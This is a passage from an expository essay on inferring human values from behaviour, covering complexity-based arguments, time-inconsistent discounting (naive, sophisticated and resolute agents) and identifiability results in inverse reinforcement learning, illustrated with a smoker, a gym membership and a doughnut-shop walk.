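Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about who is being rational and when. They point out that anyone who had a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably have solved the whole problem already. They don't have one, so their case rests on evidence about human judgement.

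A sensible pair has to account for biases such as *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair has to specify how much of each person's offer for each product comes from the digits and how much from liking the product, and do the same for every other bias. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail, because they count either every action as a mistake or none.

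This shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the policy. The policy already includes what the person would offer after seeing any digits, so anyone who has the policy can work out the size of the effect. It leaves out the judgement that the taste of the chocolate should matter and the digits should not, but that judgement could be stated quite briefly.

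Disagreement between people is better evidence, because it suggests that the policy does not by itself determine what people conclude from it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Miller traced the difference to contrasting ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in information or experience.

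They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who in 1974 studied people's views on the *Allais paradox*. In the usual version, a person first chooses between a certain $1 million (A) and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (B). The person then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million (C) and a 10% chance of $5 million (D). Many people pick A and D. Let u₁ and u₅ be the values of $1 million and $5 million, with nothing worth 0. Preferring A to B means that

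u₁ > 0.10·u₅ + 0.89·u₁, or 0.11·u₁ > 0.10·u₅,

while preferring D to C means that 0.10·u₅ > 0.11·u₁. No values for the two sums of money satisfy both.

One response is that these people have made a mistake. Another is that someone who took B and won nothing would bitterly regret passing up a guaranteed million. If they care about avoiding that regret, their choices are consistent. The behaviour therefore fits both a biased planner with a reward for money alone, as in the first response, and a sound planner with a reward that includes regret, as in the second.

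Armstrong and Mindermann report that Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which answer was rational. When the experimenters argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds, contradicting what they had said before. Other research has found that people's reports of their own values vary even with the order of the questions. A learner therefore can't simply ask people which of their choices were mistakes, because their answers depend partly on how it asks.

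How far this supports the conjecture depends on how many such disputes there are and whether they are independent. Choosing between the two readings of the Allais choices takes one bit. If a sensible account of a person had to settle 200 independent disputes of this kind, it would need 200 bits that the policy does not supply, and a simplicity prior would make it extremely improbable. But nobody has counted the disputes, and they may not be independent, since a single principle could settle many at once. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), a research plan for a mathematical theory of agents, offers something like such a principle: people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and behave differently once they learn about it. By this test, the same choices would be a mistake for those of Slovic and Tversky's participants who changed their minds and a preference for those who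 did not.

Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer people's wants from their behaviour, without success. They call this indicative and not a proof, which seems right, because a short rule can be very hard to find.

### Complicated compared with what?

The most serious objection to the conjecture is that the behaviour and the sensible pair may both be complicated, and that only the difference in their complexity matters. The shortest program that reproduces a smoker's behaviour may be a model of someone who has certain wants and pursues them imperfectly. The indifferent pair has to contain the policy, so it would then contain the sensible pair plus a pointless instruction to ignore the reward, and the sensible pair would be the simplest.

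Armstrong later put the argument more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*: a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour, so a learner needs information from somewhere else. This doesn't remove the difficulty. The shortest program that prints a million ones also contains more information than the ones do, such as whether it counts up or down, and yet its length *is* their complexity. A more exact statement of what is at stake is that, up to small terms,

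K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π),

where the last term is the number of bits needed to pick out the pair once we have the shortest program for the policy. The conjecture amounts to the claim that this term is large for a sensible pair. It could be small even if there were many candidates, since 20 bits are enough to pick one out of a million.

A reader of Armstrong's post raised a related doubt, that human behaviour contains a lot of information unrelated to anyone's beliefs or preferences. The reply was that assuming "humans are always fully rational" and do what they want explains all behaviour, and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. The assumption is shorter to state, but the explanation also needs a reward function that lists everything the person does, down to the way they hold a cigarette. Nobody has proved whether the assumption and the reward function together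 are shorter than a model with biases.

The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain the world by laws and initial conditions, and we could build a degenerate pair for them too, with an empty initial state and a law under which history happens exactly as it did. Yet physicists trust simplicity to lead them to the real laws. Inferring values is most likely different because the universe probably runs on short laws, whereas it is doubtful that a brain contains anything like a reward function. If a smoker's brain is a collection of habits, cravings and plans, its shortest description may not divide into wants and planning. Someone would then still have to decide which parts count as what the smoker wants, and simplicity wouldn't help.

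### Other ways to penalise complexity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and some degenerate pairs are slow. To choose an action, the greedy planner checks the reward for each possible action, and each check runs the whole policy to see whether the person would take that action. With 1,000 possible actions, it runs the policy 1,000 times.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two penalties for running time, one that adds its logarithm to the length of the program and one that adds the running time itself. The greedy pair is a thousand times slower, which adds only about 10 bits under the first penalty. The second could add far more, but they show how to avoid this if planners can read the program that computes the reward. The planner checks whether that program has the form "run this policy and give 1 for whatever it does". If so, it skips the comparison and runs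 the policy once. The indifferent pair doesn't need this check because it doesn't use the reward. With a time penalty included, all three degenerate pairs therefore remain about as complex as the policy itself. This doesn't settle how the sensible pair compares, so someone who thinks that a real mind is the fastest way to produce its own behaviour can still hope that such a penalty would favour that pair.

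Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner is no better. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, so it passes any limit on reward complexity, and the greedy pair passes any limit on planner complexity.

A rule that the planner and reward must be about equally complex excludes explanations that put all the behaviour in one or the other, but a combination of the two gets around it. Suppose the smoker's behaviour before noon doesn't depend on what they want, and after noon they want whatever they do. The planner then contains the morning's behaviour and the reward contains the afternoon's. By changing the hour of the switch, we can divide the complexity between them in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that people suggest most rules of this sort to escape the theorem, rather than because of any principle about planners and rewards.

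Machine learning researchers penalise complexity in many other ways, known collectively as *regularisation*. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post, noted that the proof applies specifically to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to these methods, though he thought it suggestive. Some other penalty might succeed, but someone would have to explain why it works when Kolmogorov complexity does not.

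### Simple goals, effectively pursued

Several critics would keep simplicity as a criterion but add to it. The reader of Armstrong's post who wanted a person's behaviour to score much better than random on the inferred reward also wanted that reward to be simple. Together, the two conditions exclude all three degenerate pairs. All behaviour scores the same on a reward of zero, so none does better than random. The greedy reward takes as long to describe as the policy, so it isn't simple. The anti-greedy person's behaviour gets the lowest possible score on the inferred reward, so it doesn't beat random either.

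The same reader objected that the rule tends to identify simple means instead of complicated ends. Someone who works to support a family also accumulates money, and "get money" is much shorter to write down than everything the money is for. Our smoker skilfully keeps the nicotine in their blood steady all day, which by this rule looks very much like their main goal in life.

Another commenter wondered how anyone would measure effectiveness. Human actions might, through effects nobody understands, be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. The commenter asked whether a machine should then conclude that people want that future. The first reader's side replied that learning needs some assumptions, and that many natural ones are available.

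When pressed for specifics, the reader who had offered his sandwich as evidence proposed scoring each pair of planner and reward on four criteria: how well the pair predicts behaviour, how much more reward it gives to what people did than to what they refrained from doing, how simple the planner is, and how simple the reward is. Predictive accuracy and the simplicity of the reward would carry the most weight. The score works well for the sandwich but fails for the smoker. A reward of 1 for smoking is as simple as a reward of 1 for abstaining, and since the person smoked, the second criterion always favours smoking.

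Kosoy has developed the most ambitious version of the idea, and says outright that she argues the opposite of Armstrong and Mindermann. She gives a person's policy a score g for goal-directedness with respect to a utility function U, which plays the part of the reward. The score is at least g if every policy π′ that does as well by U satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g,

where D measures how far the person's assumed beliefs depart from a simple default. A high score means that the goal is easy to state and hard to achieve.

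In chess, for example, the rules and the aim of winning fit on a page, but a program that plays like a grandmaster within a reasonable time is long, so the grandmaster scores highly for wanting to win. The score for wanting to lose is very low, because even the crudest program loses at least as often as the grandmaster does. The measure therefore distinguishes a reward from its negative, which simplicity alone could not do. It also rules out the greedy account, in which the utility function rewards doing exactly what the person does. That function is about as long as the policy, so the score is roughly zero.

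One commenter on Kosoy's agenda objected that explicit optimisers are short programs. "Try every line of play and choose the best" takes a few lines of code, so a perfect chess player could score lower than a good one. Kosoy agreed, and regards this version as a toy model that should be replaced by one that also penalises computation, since trying every line of play would take far too long.

The same commenter questioned Kosoy's conjecture that a sufficiently goal-directed policy determines its utility function. They argued that a champion at the board game Go who valued some bizarre position at −1.01 instead of −1 would presumably play the same way. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated, because one can change the utility of outcomes that follow an action the agent never takes, and she listed possible fixes.

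None of these repairs would obviously help with the smoker. Suppose two utility functions for the person's whole life are identical except that one favours smoking and the other favours abstaining. Under either, matching the person's success at work, with friends and at home takes a complicated policy, so both get a high score. If anything, the one that favours abstaining scores a little lower, because a policy without smoking could be cruder elsewhere and still do as well, and a cruder policy is shorter. Kosoy hopes to treat people as the best planners possible within their limits on computation, and then to pursue the same goals with more computation. That suits the chess player, who loses for lack of calculation, but the smoker doesn't lack computation, since never lighting a cigarette is about as simple a policy as there is.

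Other measures of goal-directedness have the same tendency. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier proposal by Orseau and colleagues, who gave simpler utility functions a higher prior probability to tell agents from devices. The paper's own measure adapts the maximum-entropy model and can score behaviour against one known utility function or a class of them. A noisily rational person who prefers to abstain would smoke at most half the time, while one who strongly prefers to smoke would do so almost always. If someone smokes at every craving, a score that depends on how well noisy rationality predicts their behaviour will therefore favour a preference for smoking.

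## People whose preferences reverse over time

A learner that cannot infer the planner from behaviour, or by preferring simpler explanations, can still take one from psychology. Psychologists and economists have described in detail one way people abandon their own plans, and it fits the smoker who resolves every morning to stop and gives in every afternoon. Such a person is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that they rank the same two future courses of action differently at different times without having learned anything new in between.

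A change of choice counts as a preference reversal only if the person has learned nothing new in between. Suppose a smoker plans at nine in the morning to refuse a cigarette at six in the evening, but then accepts it. This is a reversal if they know exactly what they knew at nine, but not if they smoke because they heard at noon that their lungs are in perfect health, since they then had a reason to change their mind.

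### How people weigh later rewards

The earlier sections used *exponential discounting*, in which a reward at delay t has a weight of γ^t for a constant factor γ. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, the weight is 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steep the curve is. The curve drops quickly over the first few steps and then flattens out.

Economists often prefer a simpler curve of the same general shape, called *quasi-hyperbolic* or beta-delta discounting. It gives the present a weight of 1 and every later moment a weight of β·δ^t, where δ is ordinary patience and β, a number below 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann formula.) Phelps and Pollak used this curve in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single person in conflict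 with their later selves, because it approximates the hyperbola and is almost as easy to calculate with as the exponential.

Suppose a cigarette gives 2 units of pleasure at once and causes 3 units of harm an hour later. The table shows how three smokers judge the six o'clock cigarette, first at six and then at nine that morning.

| Discounting | Weights at 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours | Worth at six o'clock | Worth at nine that morning |
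|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 1/2 | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | +0.5 | +0.001 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.07 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 1/2, δ = 1 | 1, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

All three smoke at six. The smoker who discounts exponentially intended to all along, while the other two would have chosen in the morning not to smoke. A learner that records only whether they smoke cannot distinguish them. It also needs data on choices made in advance, such as leaving the packet at home.

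Laibson traces the hyperbolic curve to animal experiments whose conclusions later studies extended to people. Researchers dispute what the pattern means. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found almost the same pattern in tasks that needed similar calculations but involved no delay. It grew stronger when they made the problems more complex, and it was associated with inconsistent choices and with people's doubts about their own answers. Some apparent impatience may therefore be difficulty with the calculations. Enke reports in a related working paper that ignoring such errors severely inflates estimates of present bias. These findings are about money, though, and difficulty with calculations hardly explains why a smoker gives in to a lit cigarette within reach.

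### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who makes the best possible plan today but remains free to reconsider it later. He proved that, even if everything turns out as expected, they will in general stick to the plan only if they discount the future exponentially.

A version of the proof with separate time steps is short. Let d(t) be the weight on a reward at delay t, with d(0) = 1, and compare a reward of x at delay t with a reward of y one step later. The person prefers to wait if

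d(t + 1)·y > d(t)·x,

so the decision depends on the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t). If this ratio is larger at one distance than at another, some pair of rewards will make the person prefer waiting at the first distance and not at the second. To exclude every reversal, the ratio has to be the same number γ at all distances, which makes d(t) = γ^t. In the other direction, if someone discounts exponentially, coming n steps closer to a set of rewards multiplies all their weights by the same factor, and that can't change their order.

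For the hyperbolic smoker the ratio is 1/2 at six o'clock and 10/11 nine hours earlier, so the smoker's preference will reverse between morning and evening if the cost is between 1.1 and 2 times the pleasure of the cigarette. Strotz modelled a person spreading a fixed stock of consumption over continuous time, but he explained the condition in much the same way, saying that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

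The result concerns weights that depend on how far away a reward is. Strotz points out that weights can also depend on the calendar date. He might care more about champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that preference won't shift as the day approaches. So a person who smokes only at weddings, and always planned to, is not inconsistent.

A person can also be consistent without being prudent. The exponential smoker in the table never regrets a plan and smokes every time. Strotz uses "spendthrift" for a person who keeps breaking their plans without noticing, but he concedes that such a person might save more than someone who plans consistently and discounts the future heavily.

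### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. If they buy it, they decide whether to exercise, which has a reward of −16 and brings a reward of 30 at the next step. At either decision they can go home instead, which has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

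Seen from the start, buying and exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1.

Going straight home is worth 0, and buying the membership without using it is worth −1, so the full plan is the best of the three. Once the person has paid, however, the exercise is immediate and the benefit only one step away. Continuing is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

and going home is still worth 0. The person who wanted to buy a membership and exercise now wants to go home.

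An exponential discounter with γ = 1/2 would be just as reluctant at the gym door, where exercising is again worth −1. But this person would never pay the fee, because at the start they value the plan at −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5. An exponential discounter who makes no mistakes would never pay the fee and then leave, whatever their γ, because the fee is worth paying only if the exercise will be worth doing.

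The hyperbolic person's behaviour depends on how they deal with the reversal, and Skalse and Abate define three types of agent. A *resolute* agent makes the best plan from the starting point and sticks to it. A *naive* agent makes the best plan from its current position and takes the first step, without realising that it may make a different plan later. A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts its later choices and picks the best action given those choices.

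| Agent | First decision | Second decision | Result, valued from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | +1 |
| Naive | Buys | Goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | None | 0 |

The sophisticated agent works backwards. It predicts that it would go home after buying, so its choice at the start is between paying 1 for nothing and not paying.

All three agents have the same reward function and the same discount curve. If discounting were exponential, the three definitions would coincide and all three agents would be optimal. When preferences reverse, there is no single answer to which policy is best. Skalse and Abate leave open which type of agent most closely resembles people.

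A learner that assumes consistent planning will misunderstand two of these three agents. It can explain the naive agent's fee only as a random slip or a fondness for owning memberships. The sophisticated agent looks uninterested in fitness, although exercise would have been worth 13 to them without discounting (−1 − 16 + 30). It is a further question whether that undiscounted value should count for more than the person's view at the gym door. Skalse and Abate also prove that even a learner that knows the agent's type and discount curve cannot fully recover the agent's values.

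Turning these types into planners that a learner can invert takes some extra work. A resolute agent may need to act differently in the same state depending on how much time has passed, because it keeps applying the weights it had at the start. How a sophisticated agent will later break a tie between equally good actions can affect what it should do now, so there may be several sophisticated policies with different values, and a mixture of two of them may not be sophisticated. Skalse and Abate have the agent choose among tied actions with equal probability, which leaves exactly one policy. They then add Boltzmann noise to each type.

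### When foresight makes things worse

Sophistication saved the gym-goer a wasted fee, but O'Donoghue and Rabin show in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) that it doesn't always help. In their main examples, a cinema shows a different film on each of four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the viewer, whose discounting is quasi-hyperbolic with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so any later payoff counts for half as much as an immediate one.

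In the first example, the viewer must skip one film to write a report. A time-consistent person would skip the first film, which is worth least. The naive person compares losing 3 today with half of the 5 they would lose next week, and puts the report off. They delay again in each of the next two weeks, comparing 5 with half of 8 and then 8 with half of 13, and so miss the best film. The sophisticated person foresees on the second Saturday that if they delay again, they will delay to the end, so they compare 5 with half of 13 and write the report.

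In the second example, the films and tastes are the same, but the viewer has a coupon for only one film. The naive person waits, expecting to see the last film, but in the third week prefers 8 today to half of 13 and uses the coupon. The sophisticated person foresees this, so in the second week they would take 5 over half of 8. Because they foresee that too, they take 3 over half of 5 in the first week.

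| | Time-consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the film missed for the report | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Worth of the film seen with the coupon | 13 | 8 | 3 |

The sophisticated person uses the coupon on the film they like least, reasoning that they will give in eventually and may as well do so now. A learner that assumed this choice reflected their taste in films would conclude that they like that film most.

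Sophistication can also make people look unusually disciplined. In a third example, a person has a weekend to write a paper and would be best off in the long run writing it on Saturday. A sophisticated person writes it on Friday night because they know that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday. Someone who works early may therefore still have a strong bias towards the present.

O'Donoghue and Rabin see elements of both naivety and sophistication in real people. The best evidence for sophistication is that people pay to restrict their own future choices, which a naive person would see no reason to do. Strotz took his annual salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine and earned interest. Laibson calculates that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets held by American households at the end of 1994 was in forms that are hard to spend quickly, such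 as pensions and houses, though he grants that people have other reasons to own these.

In *Paying not to go to the gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $16 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier find this hard to reconcile with standard preferences and beliefs. Overconfidence about future self-control would explain it, and the naive agent in Skalse and Abate's example behaves similarly.

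Many people are probably partly naive, meaning that they know they will be tempted but underestimate how much. Some methods for inferring values work only for naive people, or only for people who foresee their bias. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) extends the economists' methods to quasi-hyperbolic discounting by assuming that people foresee their bias correctly, and its approach does not readily extend to people who are even partly naive.

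### Inferring what a time-inconsistent person wants

Evans and colleagues define a family of models of a person, some consistent, some naive and some sophisticated, and infer which models best explain the behaviour instead of assuming one type in advance.

Each possible person chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, with a noise parameter α in the role that β played earlier. What changes is the value that goes into the rule. An action a in state s, considered at a delay of d steps, has the expected utility

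EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, d + 1, a′)],

where U plays the part of the reward function, and the expectation runs over the next state s′ and the person's next action a′. The difference between the types lies in how the person predicts a′. The naive person imagines choosing it with today's discounting, as if the delay were still d + 1. The sophisticated person imagines choosing it with a delay of 0, which is how they really will choose when the time comes. Both act with d = 0 in the present, so only the sophisticated person's predictions are right.

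A full description of a person then has five parts: their utilities U, their beliefs about the world, their type, their discount parameter k and their noise α. The learner starts with a probability for each combination and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person).

Evans and colleagues gave every parameter a uniform prior over a bounded range, divided the continuous ones into a grid, and used a program to compute the posterior by going through all the combinations. They split each restaurant's utility into a part that arrives at once and a part that arrives one step later, so a doughnut can be tempting up close even if its total utility is lower than a salad's.

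Such a learner can infer a lot from Alice's walk alone. She gave in to the doughnuts on her way to the café, although she had already passed up an identical shop nearer her starting point. A consistent planner with full knowledge who wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer shop.

Suppose that k = 1, the near shop is two steps from Alice's starting point, the second shop is three and the café is six, a doughnut is worth 10, and all the utility comes on arrival. If Alice is naive, she sets out for the café only if v/7 > 10/3, where v is the café's value, so v must be above 23. At the door of the second shop, the café is three steps away, and she gives in only if v/4 < 10, so v must be below 40. A learner that treats her as naive can therefore infer from this one walk that she values the café at between 2.3 and 4 times as much as a doughnut. Its other option is to suppose that her choices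 are very noisy.

Beth, who has similar tastes but is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the second shop. If her route takes eight steps, it is worth taking only when v/9 > 10/3, or v > 30. If v were above 40, she would not need the detour because she could walk past the doughnuts without giving in. If v were between 23 and 30, she would foresee giving in on the short route, find the long one too long, and go to the near shop for a doughnut. The learner would then observe the same behaviour as it would from a doughnut lover.

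When the learner does not know what the person believes, more explanations are possible. Beth may take the detour because she is walking to the noodle shop and thinks it is open when it is closed, in which case her route can be explained without temptation or noise.

None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When Evans and colleagues wrote the model, they left out people who smoke or eat doughnuts regardless of what they want, and people who pursue the opposite of their goals. The inference could not begin without these exclusions.

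### Doughnuts twice, the café once

Evans and colleagues' model differs most clearly from the standard method when a person eats twice at the doughnut chain and once at the café. A learner that allows only for noise infers that the person prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was a mistake. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

The café visit is important evidence here because it is Beth's journey, in which the person takes the long way round, and people seldom walk further to avoid something that doesn't tempt them. The probability is still only a little above even, and it depends on the prior. It rose when Evans and colleagues made high noise less likely in the prior, because noise was then a less plausible explanation for the detour.

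To see whether such inferences are reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them. In the first of three experiments, 120 participants saw Alice's or Beth's journey. They knew that the traveller was fully informed, and had watched two earlier trips suggesting that the traveller liked the café. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3, drawn from those that people wrote most often in a pilot study. Participants rated yielding to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth, above alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

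Unlike the first experiment, the second did not show participants any earlier trips or assure them that the traveller was well informed. Participants wrote explanations in their own words, 31 of them for a journey like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's. Most explanations fell into categories that the model could represent. The model's top three explanations for each journey matched the participants', and temptation ranked below false beliefs and plain preference in both. Alice, for instance, might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop, or might have liked the second one better. The model gives temptation less weight than explanations that work for many utility values, because temptation explains the walk only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, as the range from 23 to 40 illustrates.

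In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three trips and judged which place the person preferred. Of these, 27 (54%) chose the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59% and describe it as a majority agreeing with the model. Their stated margin of 7 points is too small, because it equals only one standard error for a sample of this size. The usual 95% interval would be about 14 points either way, from 40% to 68%, so the data are compatible with an even split.

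The two figures are also only loosely comparable, because 59% is one learner's confidence and 54% is a share of people. If all 50 participants had been 59% confident in the café and had named the more likely option, all of them would have named it. The experiment is still evidence against the rule that people value most whatever they choose most, because hardly any participants would have named the café if they had followed that rule.

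Agreement with human judges cannot confirm that the model inferred Alice's preferences correctly, because she is a drawing on a grid and nobody can check what she wanted. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at reading one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations, which is plausible, but their experiments cannot test it. The model's assumptions came from the same everyday psychology that the judges use, in which people have tastes, get tempted, and sometimes don't know that a shop has closed. If that psychology were wrong about someone, the model and the judges would make the same mistake and agree just as well. Judges from elsewhere might also favour a different model, since Miller's American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in different ways.

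The agreement supports the more modest but useful claim that Evans and colleagues have written down a version of the prior beliefs people use to judge what others want, precisely enough for a machine to use. They name finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Checks that do not rely on human judges

Researchers can instead study artificial agents, whose biases they can know in advance. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) extend the approach from temptation to attention. They infer from a driver's actions which parts of the scene the driver tends to attend to, and apply the method to simulated drivers in situations taken from real traffic recordings.

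*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies real people and a different departure from exponential discounting, in which people look only a limited distance ahead. Someone who counts everything within ten steps equally and ignores the rest can reverse their preferences, as the hyperbolic smoker does, when a distant harm comes within range. The paper's model instead combines several planners that each add up rewards explicitly for a set number of steps and use a learned estimate for what lies beyond. The planners share a single reward function, and another component sets each planner's weight based on the current situation.

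They fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On episodes not used for fitting, it predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes people have unlimited foresight.

Better prediction alone cannot show that the learner has separated planner and reward correctly. Kim and colleagues also had participants' answers to questionnaires about themselves, and measures based on the inferred foresight correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness. The model did not use those answers, so the correlations are some independent evidence that its planner describes something real about these people. They do not test the inferred reward, because the questionnaires did not cover what participants wanted from crossing the road.

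## What remains hidden about a time-inconsistent person

Suppose the learner knows exactly how a person discounts, how noisy their choices are, and whether they foresee their own reversals, so that only the reward is unknown. Skalse and Abate proved that even with unlimited observation, the learner may be unable to determine what the person would do if they were time-consistent.

### Two smokers who act alike

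The smoker from the last section, who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, gets 2 units of pleasure from a six o'clock cigarette and suffers 3 units of harm an hour later. We call this the *pleasure reward*. A second, hypothetical smoker with the same discount curve finds the cigarette unpleasant, at −1, but feels 3 units better an hour later because it has eased their withdrawal. We call this the *relief reward*. Abstaining is worth 0 to both.

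| | Pleasure reward | Relief reward |
|---|---|---|
| While smoking | 2 | −1 |
| An hour later | −3 | 3 |
| Worth at six o'clock, hyperbolic with k = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of evenings on which the person smokes (Boltzmann noise, α = 1) | 62% | 62% |
| Worth under exponential discounting, γ = 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| Worth with no discounting | −1 | 2 |

A learner cannot tell the two smokers apart from any record of their evenings. Yet with γ = 0.9, the first would do best to abstain and the second to smoke, so the learner cannot determine which to choose for them if it is designed to act as a patient, consistent person would.

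Many such pairs exist. One can be made by adding any amount x to the reward for entering a state and subtracting x/d(1) one step later, where d(1) is the person's weight on a reward one step away. The change is worth x − d(1)·x/d(1) = 0 to someone deciding whether to enter. In this example, d(1) = 1/2, and x = −3 turns the pleasure reward into the relief reward.

Skalse and Abate use this construction to prove a general theorem about environments that end after a limited number of steps. The theorem applies whenever the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end, which is true of nearly all such environments. For any true reward, there is another reward that produces identical behaviour in the hyperbolic person but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless γ equals d(1). This holds whether the person is naive, sophisticated or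 resolute.

An exponential discounter with γ = 1/2 would also value both cigarettes at 0.5, and a learner that judged on their behalf with γ = 0.9 would also be unable to tell what to recommend. But that learner can use the person's own γ, and then every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same recommendation. The hyperbolic smoker has no such γ. A γ of 1/2 matches their curve at a delay of one hour, but at two hours it gives a weight of 1/4 where they give 1/3. Skalse and Abate show that if the two kinds of discounting differ at any delay that can occur within an episode, there is some environment where they differ in which rewards they make equivalent.

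The theorem shows only that a rival reward exists, and in some environments that rival may be absurd. The relief reward isn't, since many people smoke to stop feeling bad.

### Potential shaping without a formula

The learner might do better by also watching what the smoker does in the mornings. Suppose that at nine o'clock the smoker can throw the packet away, which rules out smoking that evening. Evaluated at nine, the evening cigarette is worth 2/10 − 3/11 = −0.07 under the pleasure reward and −1/10 + 3/11 = +0.17 under the relief reward. A sophisticated smoker therefore leans towards throwing the packet away under the pleasure reward and towards keeping it under the relief reward.

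This separates the two rewards as they stand, but a small change to the relief reward makes them indistinguishable again. If carrying the packet is a nuisance worth −0.25 at nine o'clock, keeping it scores −0.07 again. The smoker with the relief reward and the nuisance then behaves exactly like one with the pleasure reward, both morning and evening.

These two rewards differ by *sophisticated potential shaping*. In each state, the change of reward raises or lowers the sophisticated person's scores for all the available actions by the same amount. In symbols,

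Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s),

where each Q is the value the person gives an action when choosing it, knowing what they will really do later. *Naive potential shaping* has the same definition, except that the person scores each action as if they were going to follow their current plan. A Boltzmann chooser responds only to gaps between scores, so subtracting Φ(s) from all of them changes nothing. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour fixes a sophisticated person's reward up to sophisticated shaping and a naive person's up to naive shaping, and no further.

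The two kinds of shaping can require different changes. A naive smoker with the pleasure reward expects to resist the evening cigarette, so keeping the packet scores 0 instead of −0.07. The nuisance has to be 0.17 to make the relief reward match.

The formula for ordinary potential shaping, γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), needs only the potentials at the two ends of a move. This works because exponential discounting shrinks the value of everything in the future by the same fraction at each step. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't, so the value of a reward from a distance depends on when each part of it arrives. Both cigarettes are worth 0.5 at six o'clock, for example, but they have different values at nine. If the sophisticated smoker decided about the packet at noon, the nuisance would have to be 0.32.

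Skalse and Abate therefore construct the second reward by working backwards. They start with the states just before the end and subtract the chosen potentials from the rewards there. At each earlier state, they recalculate what the person expects from then on and set the reward so that the scores shift by the right amount. This works for any potentials, but the reward has to be recalculated for each environment.

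### Exclusion restrictions

The packet's nuisance value caused the problem, so the learner could assume that keeping or discarding a packet is worth nothing in itself. Economists call this an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some feature of a situation affects what happens later but not the immediate payoff. If people respond to that feature, they must be responding to its later effects.

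Let s be the immediate worth of the cigarette and h its worth an hour later, with abstaining still worth 0. From a sophisticated smoker's evening and morning choices, the learner obtains

s + h/2 = 0.5 and s/10 + h/11 = −0.07.

The only solution, before rounding, is the pleasure reward, with s = 2 and h = −3. A naive smoker's morning choice shows only that smoking, viewed from nine o'clock, looked no better than abstaining, so any s of at least 1.11 fits. This still establishes that the cigarette does more harm than good without discounting.

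With α = 1, the sophisticated smoker throws the packet away on 52% of mornings under the pleasure reward and 46% under the original relief reward. In practice, an observer would need roughly 270 mornings of data for this difference to reach two standard errors.

Economists usually face a harder problem because they don't know how people discount. Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that choices alone cannot identify even an exponential discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2018) restate this result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Even with the reward of an anchor action fixed at zero, for every discount factor, exactly one set of rewards fits the data. Many researchers have just chosen a plausible value, such as 0.95.

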